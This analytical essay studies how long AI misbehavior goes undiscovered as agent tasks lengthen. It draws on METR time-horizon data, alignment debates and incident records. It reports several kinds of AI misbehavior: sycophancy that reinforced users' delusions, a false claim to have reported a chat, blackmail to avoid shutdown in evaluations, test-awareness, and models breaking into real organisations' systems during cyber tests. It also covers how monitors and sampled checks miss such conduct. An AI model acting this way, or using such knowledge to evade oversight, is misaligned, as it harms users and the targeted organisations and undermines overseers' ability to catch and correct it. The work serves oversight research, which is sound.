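# Whether AI misbehavior takes longer to discover as tasks grow longer and harder to check

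## What discovery delay means and why it matters

Discovery delay is the time between an AI system's misbehavior and its recognition by someone who could act on it. The delay can be as short as ten seconds, as when someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, reads "Sydney", and corrects it because they know better. It can be much longer when a company sets an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor) to write software for a day. Suppose the agent misinterprets what a function returns in hour three, builds six more hours of work on the mistake, and hands over a program that runs. If nobody reviews the work from hour three, the mistake can go unnoticed. AI systems do far more day-long work now than they did two years ago, but whether their faults have begun to take longer to discover is an open question.

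Misbehavior means an AI system doing something that its developer or user would reject if they knew all the facts, such as making a false report of success, taking a forbidden action, or making a serious hidden error. The definition doesn't require bad intent. It covers both an agent that deletes a folder against instructions and one that confuses dollars with euros, because a person has to discover the problem in either case. However, a system that conceals what it did will probably escape notice for longer than one that made a mistake, so an average discovery delay across both kinds may not describe either accurately.

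Day-long jobs like the one above are long-horizon tasks, in which an AI system takes many dependent steps over hours or days with little human input. A job counts as one long task only if its steps depend on each other. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the nonprofit METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Debugging a complex system does count when each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Anyone checking such work needs the same context, and will learn little from hour seven without hours one to six. An agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, including its reasoning, its actions and the results it received. A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads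 an agent's actions or reasoning and flags problems. Its catch rate is the share of real errors that it detects.

The same fault can have two discovery delays. The single-error delay is the discovery delay for one error in one run. The recurring-behavior delay runs from a model's first use until anyone recognizes a behavior that it shows repeatedly. Suppose a model habitually reports that tests passed when it never ran them. Any one false report may go unnoticed for months. But if the model does ten thousand jobs a day, and one user in a thousand reads the trajectory closely, any one of ten people a day could catch the habit.

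Longer tasks can delay the discovery of a single error but speed up the recognition of a pattern. A longer run has more steps to check, so any given error takes longer to find. It also gives a recurring misbehavior more chances to occur, so someone who reads the trajectory may see it several times. Whether the second effect outweighs the first depends on how many runs there are and how often anyone checks them, and it easily may not. If a thousand users each see one odd result and fix it without further thought, nobody recognizes a pattern.

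### Four stages

A delay has four parts, and they respond to different remedies.

1. The error produces a visible sign, such as a crash, a strange number or a complaint.
2. Someone looks at the place where the sign is.
3. That person recognizes that what they see is wrong.
4. Someone traces the fault to the model, and not to a colleague, old data or bad luck.

In an invented case, a hospital group asks an agent to write a program that combines patient records from eleven clinics and reports readmissions each month. In the third hour of a nine-hour run, the agent joins two tables by patient number, and the join drops every patient whose number begins with a zero, including a third of the patients at one clinic. The program runs, its tests pass, and the agent reports that the job is done. This is a silent failure, meaning a run that failed but whose final state shows no sign of it.

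The first sign appears on day 20, when the first monthly report shows that clinic's readmissions down by a third. The manager opens the report on day 31 and takes the drop for good news, since the clinic hired a discharge nurse in the spring. On day 45 the nurse mentions her own tally, which is much higher, and the manager realizes that the reported figure is wrong. An analyst first suspects the clinic's new records software and spends a week on it before finding the faulty join in the agent's trajectory on day 52. The delay comes to 52 days: 20 until the sign appeared, 11 until someone looked, 14 until she recognized the error and 7 to trace the cause.

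The nine-hour run accounts for almost none of the 20-day delay. Its length matters indirectly, because it is why nobody read the trajectory, where the row counts before and after the join had differed since hour three. Someone reading the trajectory could have seen the mismatch as soon as it appeared, so the 20 days applied only to people who waited for the output. A monitor that compared the row counts could have flagged the join within minutes. More frequent meetings would have saved at most 11 days, and would not have helped a manager who took the number for good news.

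Many organizations would also have stopped on day 45. The manager can then correct the report by hand and has little reason to care which line of code caused the error. But the model's developer learns nothing until someone traces the fault and reports it, so the recurring-behavior delay can continue long after the hospital has corrected its own numbers.

Any of the stages can also fail to happen. An error that nobody finds has no discovery date, so it is missing from every average of discovery delays, which makes those averages too low. This bias affects nearly all evidence on the subject. A fall in the average delay could mean that people find errors sooner, or that they have stopped finding the hard ones.

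### Why the delay matters

Developers can correct a fault in a model or its successor only if they know about it. Iterative deployment means releasing systems in stages so that developers can fix problems seen in use before wider or more capable releases. This depends on discovering those problems before the next stage. If a developer releases a new model every three months and a fault typically takes two weeks to discover, the developer can deal with it before the next release. If it takes ten months, three successors are already in use, and they may well share the fault if the developer trained them in much the same way.

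Until then the faulty model keeps working and people build on what it produces. In the hospital case, the group might have cut staff at the clinic because of the report, or used its numbers in next year's budget, and by day 52 somebody would have to reverse those decisions as well as fix the join. Other agents may have based their own programs on the faulty program.

Discovery delay is distinct from harm. A wrong figure in a slide deck that nobody opens can stay undiscovered forever without doing any harm. An agent that wipes a company's only copy of a database does its damage immediately, however quickly the owner notices. Delay matters most when a fault's damage accumulates or when a model will repeat the fault.

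### Time horizon

The usual measure of how long a task AI can handle is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it in the version with a 50% success rate. To measure it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task, and where no reliable time exists METR falls back on estimates. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

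p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness with which success falls off. At t = h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon lies where (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon describes the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If that ratio holds for longer tasks, a reviewer can receive within a day or so work that would have taken a colleague a week. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so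 a user could not have known from length alone which tasks to check.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a fault takes a year to discover, the newest models by then can handle tasks about ten times as long as the newest models could when the fault first appeared.

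The work-week figure is uncertain. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its previous task set in January, only 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human times for them are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and found that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forty-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

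The growth rate is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. However, ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, that stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, without more data from METR. Multiplying human time by the same factor also does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

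### Length and checking cost

Work is hard to check when it takes a lot of time, skill or money to tell whether it is right. Longer tasks are not necessarily harder to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but a single multiplication confirms the answer. A programmer may spend a week making a slow calculation run in under a second, and a stopwatch and a comparison with the old output are then enough to check most of the result. Short answers can also be hard to check. The claim "this coating will last forty years" takes one line, but nobody can fully confirm it for decades. An AI system can suggest a new research direction in a sentence, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing such a direction as an example of a task where success is ill-defined or slow to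 confirm.

The time horizon measures only task length, and METR took the measurements behind the original chart on self-contained, well-specified tasks chosen to be easy to check, with success criteria that a computer can evaluate. At a model's 50% horizon, about half the runs fail. In METR's suite, a program identifies those failures, but most employers have no such program for most of the work they give agents. A rising horizon by itself is therefore weak evidence that discovery is slowing down.

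Automated checks still leave work for people. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual flagging to search its runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score by a trick instead of doing the task. Several human reviewers then go through the flagged runs. About a thousand runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole evaluation, with repairs and review, takes at least one to two weeks. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm, which suggests that some work that passes an automatic test has faults a careful reader would object to.

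Figures from inside the AI companies show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's researchers use agents, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam estimates that the horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the extrapolations for the same models are 33 and 41 times higher. The tasks and settings differ, so the effort of checking cannot fully explain the gap. But a reader who takes "a work week" to describe everyday use will overestimate the length of the tasks that people can safely delegate without reading the output.

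Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy and developers can train directly against them. If people used the models only for such work, tasks could grow much longer without errors going undiscovered for much longer, but people also use them for work that no program can score. For METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers had to judge the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, though newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish.

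## Why longer tasks might slow discovery, and why they might not

A short calculation shows how people could find a chatbot's bad habit within an hour and an agent's only after a year or more. Suppose people start n runs of a model a day, and a behavior appears in a share p of them. Somebody checks a share c of all runs, and a check of a run that contains the behavior detects it with probability q, the catch rate. Each run then leads to a catch with probability p·c·q. That gives n·p·c·q catches a day on average, and the expected wait for the first one is

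1 / (n·p·c·q) days.

The two cases below use invented numbers. In the chat case, half the users read their answer closely enough to count as checking it. In the agent case, people check only one run in ten, and are less likely to spot the fault when they do.

| | Chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a day (n) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of runs with the behavior (p) | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Share of runs that people check (c) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
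| Catch rate (q) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Catches a day | 25 | 0.002 |
| Expected wait | about an hour | 500 days |

The wait for agents is 12,500 times as long. Fewer runs account for a factor of 1,000, rarer checks for 5 and the lower catch rate for 2.5. Only the last two relate to the length or difficulty of the work, and together they make the wait 12.5 times as long. If people started a million agent runs a day and nothing else changed, the expected wait would be 12 hours. Misbehavior by a new kind of agent may therefore take a long time to discover mostly because few people use the agent yet.

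Individual waits vary widely around the 500-day average. If catches come at random, the chance that nobody has caught a behavior after t days is e^(−t/500), so about one behavior in seven would go uncaught for more than 1,000 days. A developer who releases a new model every 90 days would have about a one in six chance of learning of a behavior before the next release.

The formula assumes that the developer learns of a behavior the first time someone catches it. If only one in twenty of the people who notice the behavior report it to the developer, the chat delay grows to 19 hours and the agent delay to 27 years. The formula also assumes that all behaviors are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that checkers catch half of agent behaviors 40% of the time and never catch the other half, which still averages to a catch rate of 0.2. They would find a behavior in the first half after 250 days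 on average, but would never find one in the second half, however many checks they added.

More runs don't make a given error in a given run more likely to be caught. With the invented figures, the chance that someone checks the run and catches the error (c·q) is 25% for chat and 2% for agents. The remaining errors stay hidden until they cause visible trouble.

### How length changes the odds

In the table, agents show the behavior exactly as often as the chatbot does. That is probably unrealistic, because a run with more steps has more chances to go wrong. If each step has an independent chance of 0.001 of containing a certain error, the chance that a run of k steps contains it at least once is

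1 − (1 − 0.001)^k.

A behavior with a 1 in 1,000 chance per step has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10 steps, and about a 63% chance in 1,000 steps. For a rarer behavior, the chance grows almost in proportion to length. A behavior with a 1 in 100,000 chance per step appears in about 1 in 10,000 chats of 10 steps and about 1 in 100 agent runs of 1,000 steps. Using 1 in 100 as the rate for agent runs cuts their expected wait from 500 days to 5.

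However, the catch rate may fall as runs get longer. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 random steps of every run they open. They read all of a 50-step run but only a twentieth of a 1,000-step run. The longer run is about 20 times as likely to contain a rare behavior, but the reviewer is only a twentieth as likely to read the step where it happens, so the two effects cancel. How soon people recognize the habit then depends on how many steps they read each day in total, not on whether those steps come from a few long runs or many short ones.

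Longer tasks would still make people slower to recognize a habit if they read fewer steps overall or found each step harder to judge. Steps that depend on earlier ones may well be harder to judge. For a single error, nothing offsets the effect of added length, and the chance that the reviewer reads the faulty step drops from 100% to 5%.

Some behaviors also appear only in long runs. If an agent's runs last ten minutes, it can't drift from an instruction it received six hours ago. Years of experience with short runs would give developers no warning of such a behavior.

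### Learning from each release

The main reason to expect short delays is that developers learn from use and fix what they find. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes an "iterative, empirical approach" to making AI systems follow human intent, in which researchers try to align capable systems, see what works and refine their methods. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to releases. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive as a sudden jump, which it could prepare for only by treating existing systems with outsized caution, so it initially held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks developers can make the next one safe if they "learn from the current system". In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon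 models* (2026), OpenAI reports that its experience with a long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the debate over whether AI abilities could suddenly grow beyond developers' control, argues that developers "gain some experience with each successive generation of models" and add whatever was missing to the training data or to the written specification of how the model should behave. The commenter sees this as a reason for more optimism, though not a guarantee of success, and warns that AI systems that improve themselves without a human in the loop could undermine it.

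Pessimists often compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who had many children, yet people now use contraception, so a process that selects for one goal can produce minds that pursue others. An optimist can answer that developers can retrain a model in months, while selection takes many human generations to correct genes. But selection makes a harmful gene rarer even if nobody has identified it, because its carriers have fewer children. Developers can start correcting a fault only after they discover it, so they are faster than evolution only if the discovery delay is short.

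Results from 2025 support the optimists on faults that developers know how to test for. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic, where Leike works on alignment, measures these faults. An auditing model tries to make the tested model misbehave by putting it in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. Another model then judges how the tested model behaved. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, was much better aligned than the two models Anthropic released on May 22. Opus 4.5 was better again on November 24, which makes two rounds of correction in 186 days. Some additional training data and prompts brought the measured rate of harmful acts by models working as agents to essentially zero.

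Leike calls this work alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", and many current methods won't work the same way once people can no longer follow a model's actions. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly says that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

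According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's 2025 post set a burden of proof that favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a rule is riskier when faults take longer to discover, because a model can be released before anyone has evidence of its faults.

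### Faults that iteration can miss

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that people can usually fix problems they can see, but thinks ordinary processes can hide problems from them. In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers still have the same problems.

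Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. If the raters systematically overlook some kind of problem, training removes the problems they notice and favors the ones they miss. Nobody has to intend this, and it can happen even with weak models. One objection is that organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that such problems often stay hidden until a disaster, and that with twentieth-century technology it was hard for a disaster to kill everyone. The objection has little bearing on discovery delay, since people can survive a problem that they discover late.

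A rise in the average delay would not prove Wentworth right, though. Suppose that 80 of 100 faults take two days to discover and the other 20 take fifty days, for an average of 11.6 days. If the developer fixes 70 of the quick ones, the average for the remaining 30 is 34 days. The average delay has almost tripled, even though the product is better and nobody has hidden anything. Supporting Wentworth's claim would require evidence that training makes faults less visible than they would otherwise be.

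Good test results can also mislead. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) contrasts AI with cars, for which crash tests and drives on quiet roads are a fair guide to what will happen in traffic. If researchers change how they train an AI system and then catch it deceiving people less often, it may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won seven Tours de France in a row while testers caught many of his competitors. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career.

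Anthropic's 2025 results raise the same question, which the company has tried to answer. According to Leike, its researchers found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize when it was being tested. The final model was less aware of tests and better behaved. If it had been behaving well only because it recognized the tests, reducing that awareness should have made its scores worse. This result is fairly good evidence of real improvement, although other changes in training may have contributed, and Leike can't speak for other companies' models.

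A model that recognizes checks misbehaves less often in the runs people check than in the rest, so adding more checks of the same kind won't help much. Karnofsky suggests randomized audits, with extra effort to catch deception in the selected cases. If a model can't tell which runs people will audit, it can't limit its misbehavior to the others.

Checks sometimes fail because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as advertised, and the plans spread online. Nobody thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and the catch rate for this kind of fault is zero until somebody does, because testing the 
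device as a generator wouldn't lead anyone to the question.

Leaded gasoline is Wentworth's historical example of a slow sign. It made engines run more smoothly, but only decades of large-scale use could have revealed the harm. To cover such cases, we can add a term, L, for the time before any sign appears, making the expected wait L + 1/(n·p·c·q). If L is ten years and the other numbers match the chat example, the delay is ten years and one hour. People can sometimes shorten L with a faster test, as when engineers heat a coating to age it in weeks instead of decades, but they have to suspect the failure before they can design a test for it.

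Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) discusses goals that people can't easily measure. For example, trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects AI to make people much better at pursuing measurable goals, so that figures such as profits or reported crime improve while the things they stand for get worse. He expects people to notice and choose better measures "for a while", until the corrections become too complex for human reasoning and themselves require trial and error. There may then be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails", in which case discovery would be delayed indefinitely.

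Leike (2022) accepts part of this, writing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that developers can optimize an imperfect metric "for a while before we need a better metric". He and Christiano both think that imperfect measures work at first, but they disagree about whether people will notice in time when a measure stops working. Christiano's essay can't settle this because it gives no estimate of how quickly measures should fail, and commenters have complained that it has few concrete details.

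Christiano also thinks that fixing small failures quickly could delay the response to a large danger. Society may not act until it gets a clear warning, and if developers handle small failures well, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". This could happen, but small failures leave records, and a developer who recognizes a pattern across many of them can act without waiting for a bigger failure.

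Another worry is that nobody can test alignment methods on models smarter than people until such models exist. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* replies that existing models are already "pretty smart and very aligned", so developers can use them to monitor the next generation. This works as long as each generation can catch most of the next one's misbehavior. Christiano doubts this will keep working, because monitors can suppress an influence-seeking system only if they have knowledge the system lacks.

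Karnofsky had a related concern in 2022, that AI systems were still too weak to deceive and manipulate people, so studying them was like studying human medicine only in mice. But by 2025, Leike reports, OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and most of the early models with heavy reinforcement learning would readily blackmail people to avoid being discontinued, so researchers could observe such behavior and work on it. Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed Karnofsky, describes earlier safety work as "frustrating and low feedback", and Karnofsky thinks this has completely reversed.

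Karnofsky's comparison with King Lear has held up better. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, and an AI system might likewise behave well only as long as people can shut it down. Volkswagen programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out partly by testing cars on the road. Nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over just to see what it does, but an employer can look for ordinary faults in an agent's work by checking a random sample of real jobs.

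### Whether checking is easier than producing

The highest possible catch rate on long work depends partly on whether the work is easier to check than to do. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that it often is. For example, a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Preparation can make checking even easier, since anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests can check any number of programs. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds that people can run code, put a mathematical proof through a proof assistant (a program that checks each logical step), or click a link to see whether it is real.

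Some of these checks verify less than they seem to. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Clicking a link shows that a page exists, but someone still has to read it to know whether it supports the claim.

Wei thinks some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as much work to check as to do. The same is true of some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code takes as long as writing it. The hospital program that dropped patients may well have been one of these. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is good for people can take years.

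Leike's 2022 essay defends a broader principle, "Evaluation is easier than generation". The essay's plan depends on this principle, because AI systems would do alignment research and people would evaluate the results. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write, by Leike's estimate, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even with so little reviewing time, committees in an experiment agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

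That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they overlook the same error. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing papers that get into NeurIPS, and recognizing such papers is a different skill from finding the wrong line in an analysis.

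Wentworth's counterexamples involve people who know too little to judge. In one, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and sulfur. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord can't tell which is right without far more background knowledge, and listening to them debate doesn't help. Wentworth grants that the lord could test a batch, but only by mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. Hiring an expert may not solve the problem either, because people who know little about a field have trouble telling good experts from bad ones.

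The lord's problem is less severe in software, where someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking into a copy of the program. Even in difficult work, it is often easy to confirm a fault that somebody has pointed out, but it is much harder to confirm that there are no faults. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Leike proposes discarding any work that people can't rigorously evaluate. This would also discard some correct work, and Leike accepts that the loss could be substantial.

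Checking gets harder when the producer wants to hide something. If reviewers fear that code contains a trap, they can't just run it, and Leike thinks it could be easier to rewrite the code than to find the flaw. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that even ordinary optimization can cause this problem, because developers who select research that looks promising to reviewers also select research that fools them, and evaluation is then no longer easier than generation. Another commenter replied that it is very unclear how big this problem is for alignment research.

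Wei and Leike are most convincing on work a checker can run or compare with a known answer, provided the test covers everything that matters. Wentworth is more convincing where a flaw lies outside the test, takes years to appear, or can be spotted only with knowledge the checker lacks. A long job can include both kinds of work. For example, an agent building a sales forecast may write code that passes every test but base the forecast on an assumption about next year's prices, which nobody can check until then. Some tasks are hard to check only because checks are expensive, and a reader of *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to automate those much sooner than the others.

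Even where checking work is much easier than producing it, people may not keep up. At Leike's ratio of 12 hours to 1,000, one full-time reviewer could check the output of about 83 researchers. If a company's agents produce as much work as 830 researchers and the company still has one reviewer, nine-tenths of the work goes unchecked. To check all of it, the company would need ten reviewers, or automated checks, which are getting cheaper.

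## Incident records: chat releases compared with long autonomous runs

For some AI failures, companies and journalists have published both the date of the misbehavior and the date somebody noticed it. The time between the two varies widely for both chat models and agents. OpenAI acknowledged within a day that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, but other chat faults took months to come to light. Anthropic took months to learn that its models had broken into strangers' computer systems during tests that ran for ten hours or more, though people caught some other agents within days.

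### A chat fault that users saw at once

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, praising users and agreeing with them whatever they said. People posted screenshots in which it applauded absurd business ideas and congratulated a user for stopping their medication. On April 25, one user complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the model had become a yes-man. Altman replied that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

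Every factor in the formula for expected waits favored quick discovery. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the flattery appeared in many of their conversations. They read the replies and needed no expertise to recognize flattery.

The delay may have been longer than it looks. On April 27 Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", and the user who complained on April 25 was describing how the model had behaved for some time. If the fault began with the previous update, released on March 27, OpenAI took about a month to acknowledge it.

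OpenAI explained what its tests had missed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2. The update did well on automated tests, and users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the scores and released it. It later called this the wrong decision. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem by weakening the signal that had been limiting flattery.

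This is close to Wentworth's worry about training on human approval, except that the fault didn't stay hidden for long. People rated one reply at a time, and a compliment can look fine in one reply, but they were annoyed once they had seen it in twenty.

### Chat faults that took months

The same tendency to agree was much harder to recognize when it built up over a long conversation. Some people spent days or weeks discussing a supposed discovery or spiritual mission with ChatGPT, which encouraged them as their beliefs drifted further from reality. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had warned in 2023 that chatbots might encourage such beliefs in people prone to psychosis. Rolling Stone reported on these cases on May 4, 2025, largely from the accounts of partners and relatives, and The New York Times followed on June 13. On August 4 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed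 to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

That acknowledgment came 92 days after the Rolling Stone article and almost 15 months after GPT-4o's release. Nobody knows when the first case occurred, so the delay before the first report could have been a few weeks or most of a year.

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whom The New York Times profiled in August 2025. Over 21 days in May, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory that he came to believe could break the internet's security. He asked more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT's replies reassured him each time. He stopped believing in the theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which had no access to the earlier conversation and responded that the theory was almost certainly wrong.

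Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analyzed the transcript with automated classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025, before the conversation began. More than 85% of the model's messages in a sample showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. The model also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. A user who believes such a message has less reason to contact the company.

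Brooks read what the model wrote, unlike the owner of a day-long coding agent. The catch rate was low because the output had persuaded the person checking it. Relatives could see that something was wrong, but many hadn't read the conversations, and they struggled to tell whether the chatbot or an illness had caused the change. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them would have had those signs without ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed.

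OpenAI acknowledged a related fault on August 26, 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. It wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. On the same day, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide in April sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness over time, so some of its staff must have known about it before the public acknowledgment.

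Microsoft had recognized a similar weakness much sooner. It launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and reported eight days later that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to replies in the wrong tone. On February 17 it limited sessions to five questions. The early testers included journalists, and Bing's replies in long sessions were bizarre enough to make news. People can therefore discover a fault in long conversations quickly if the replies look strange to them.

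### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how three models broke into the systems of real organizations during these exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic had misunderstood the setup with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

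Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

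The earliest of these incidents took place in April 2026, and for months nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of them. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its old test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest incident had therefore gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on its date in April. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. It could reach only two of them, and neither had detected anything.

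Almost all of this delay came before anyone searched the transcripts. The signs were there from the start, and people recognized them within a day once a search began. In the Mythos 5 case, PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but nobody traced it to an AI model until Anthropic's review.

Low sampling helps explain why nobody looked. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, all the incidents happened in a category of activity where monitoring sampled only 0.2%. The three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times. If the sampling was random, it had about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed nearly 12 million runs, on average, to catch one such case, even if it recognized every case it sampled.

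The July review also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The AI agents Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August, six to eight months after the incident, while gathering transcripts for a planned independent investigation by METR.

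Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Such scans might shorten future delays in discovery if they can also recognize kinds of misbehavior nobody has described yet.

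Each of the seven runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Few people would read all 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run, but someone who read the first twentieth could have stopped the run long before the model published the package. The model reached the real internet at about action 30, and at action 81 it wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", before persuading itself otherwise. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the incidents.

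### A second look at the cause

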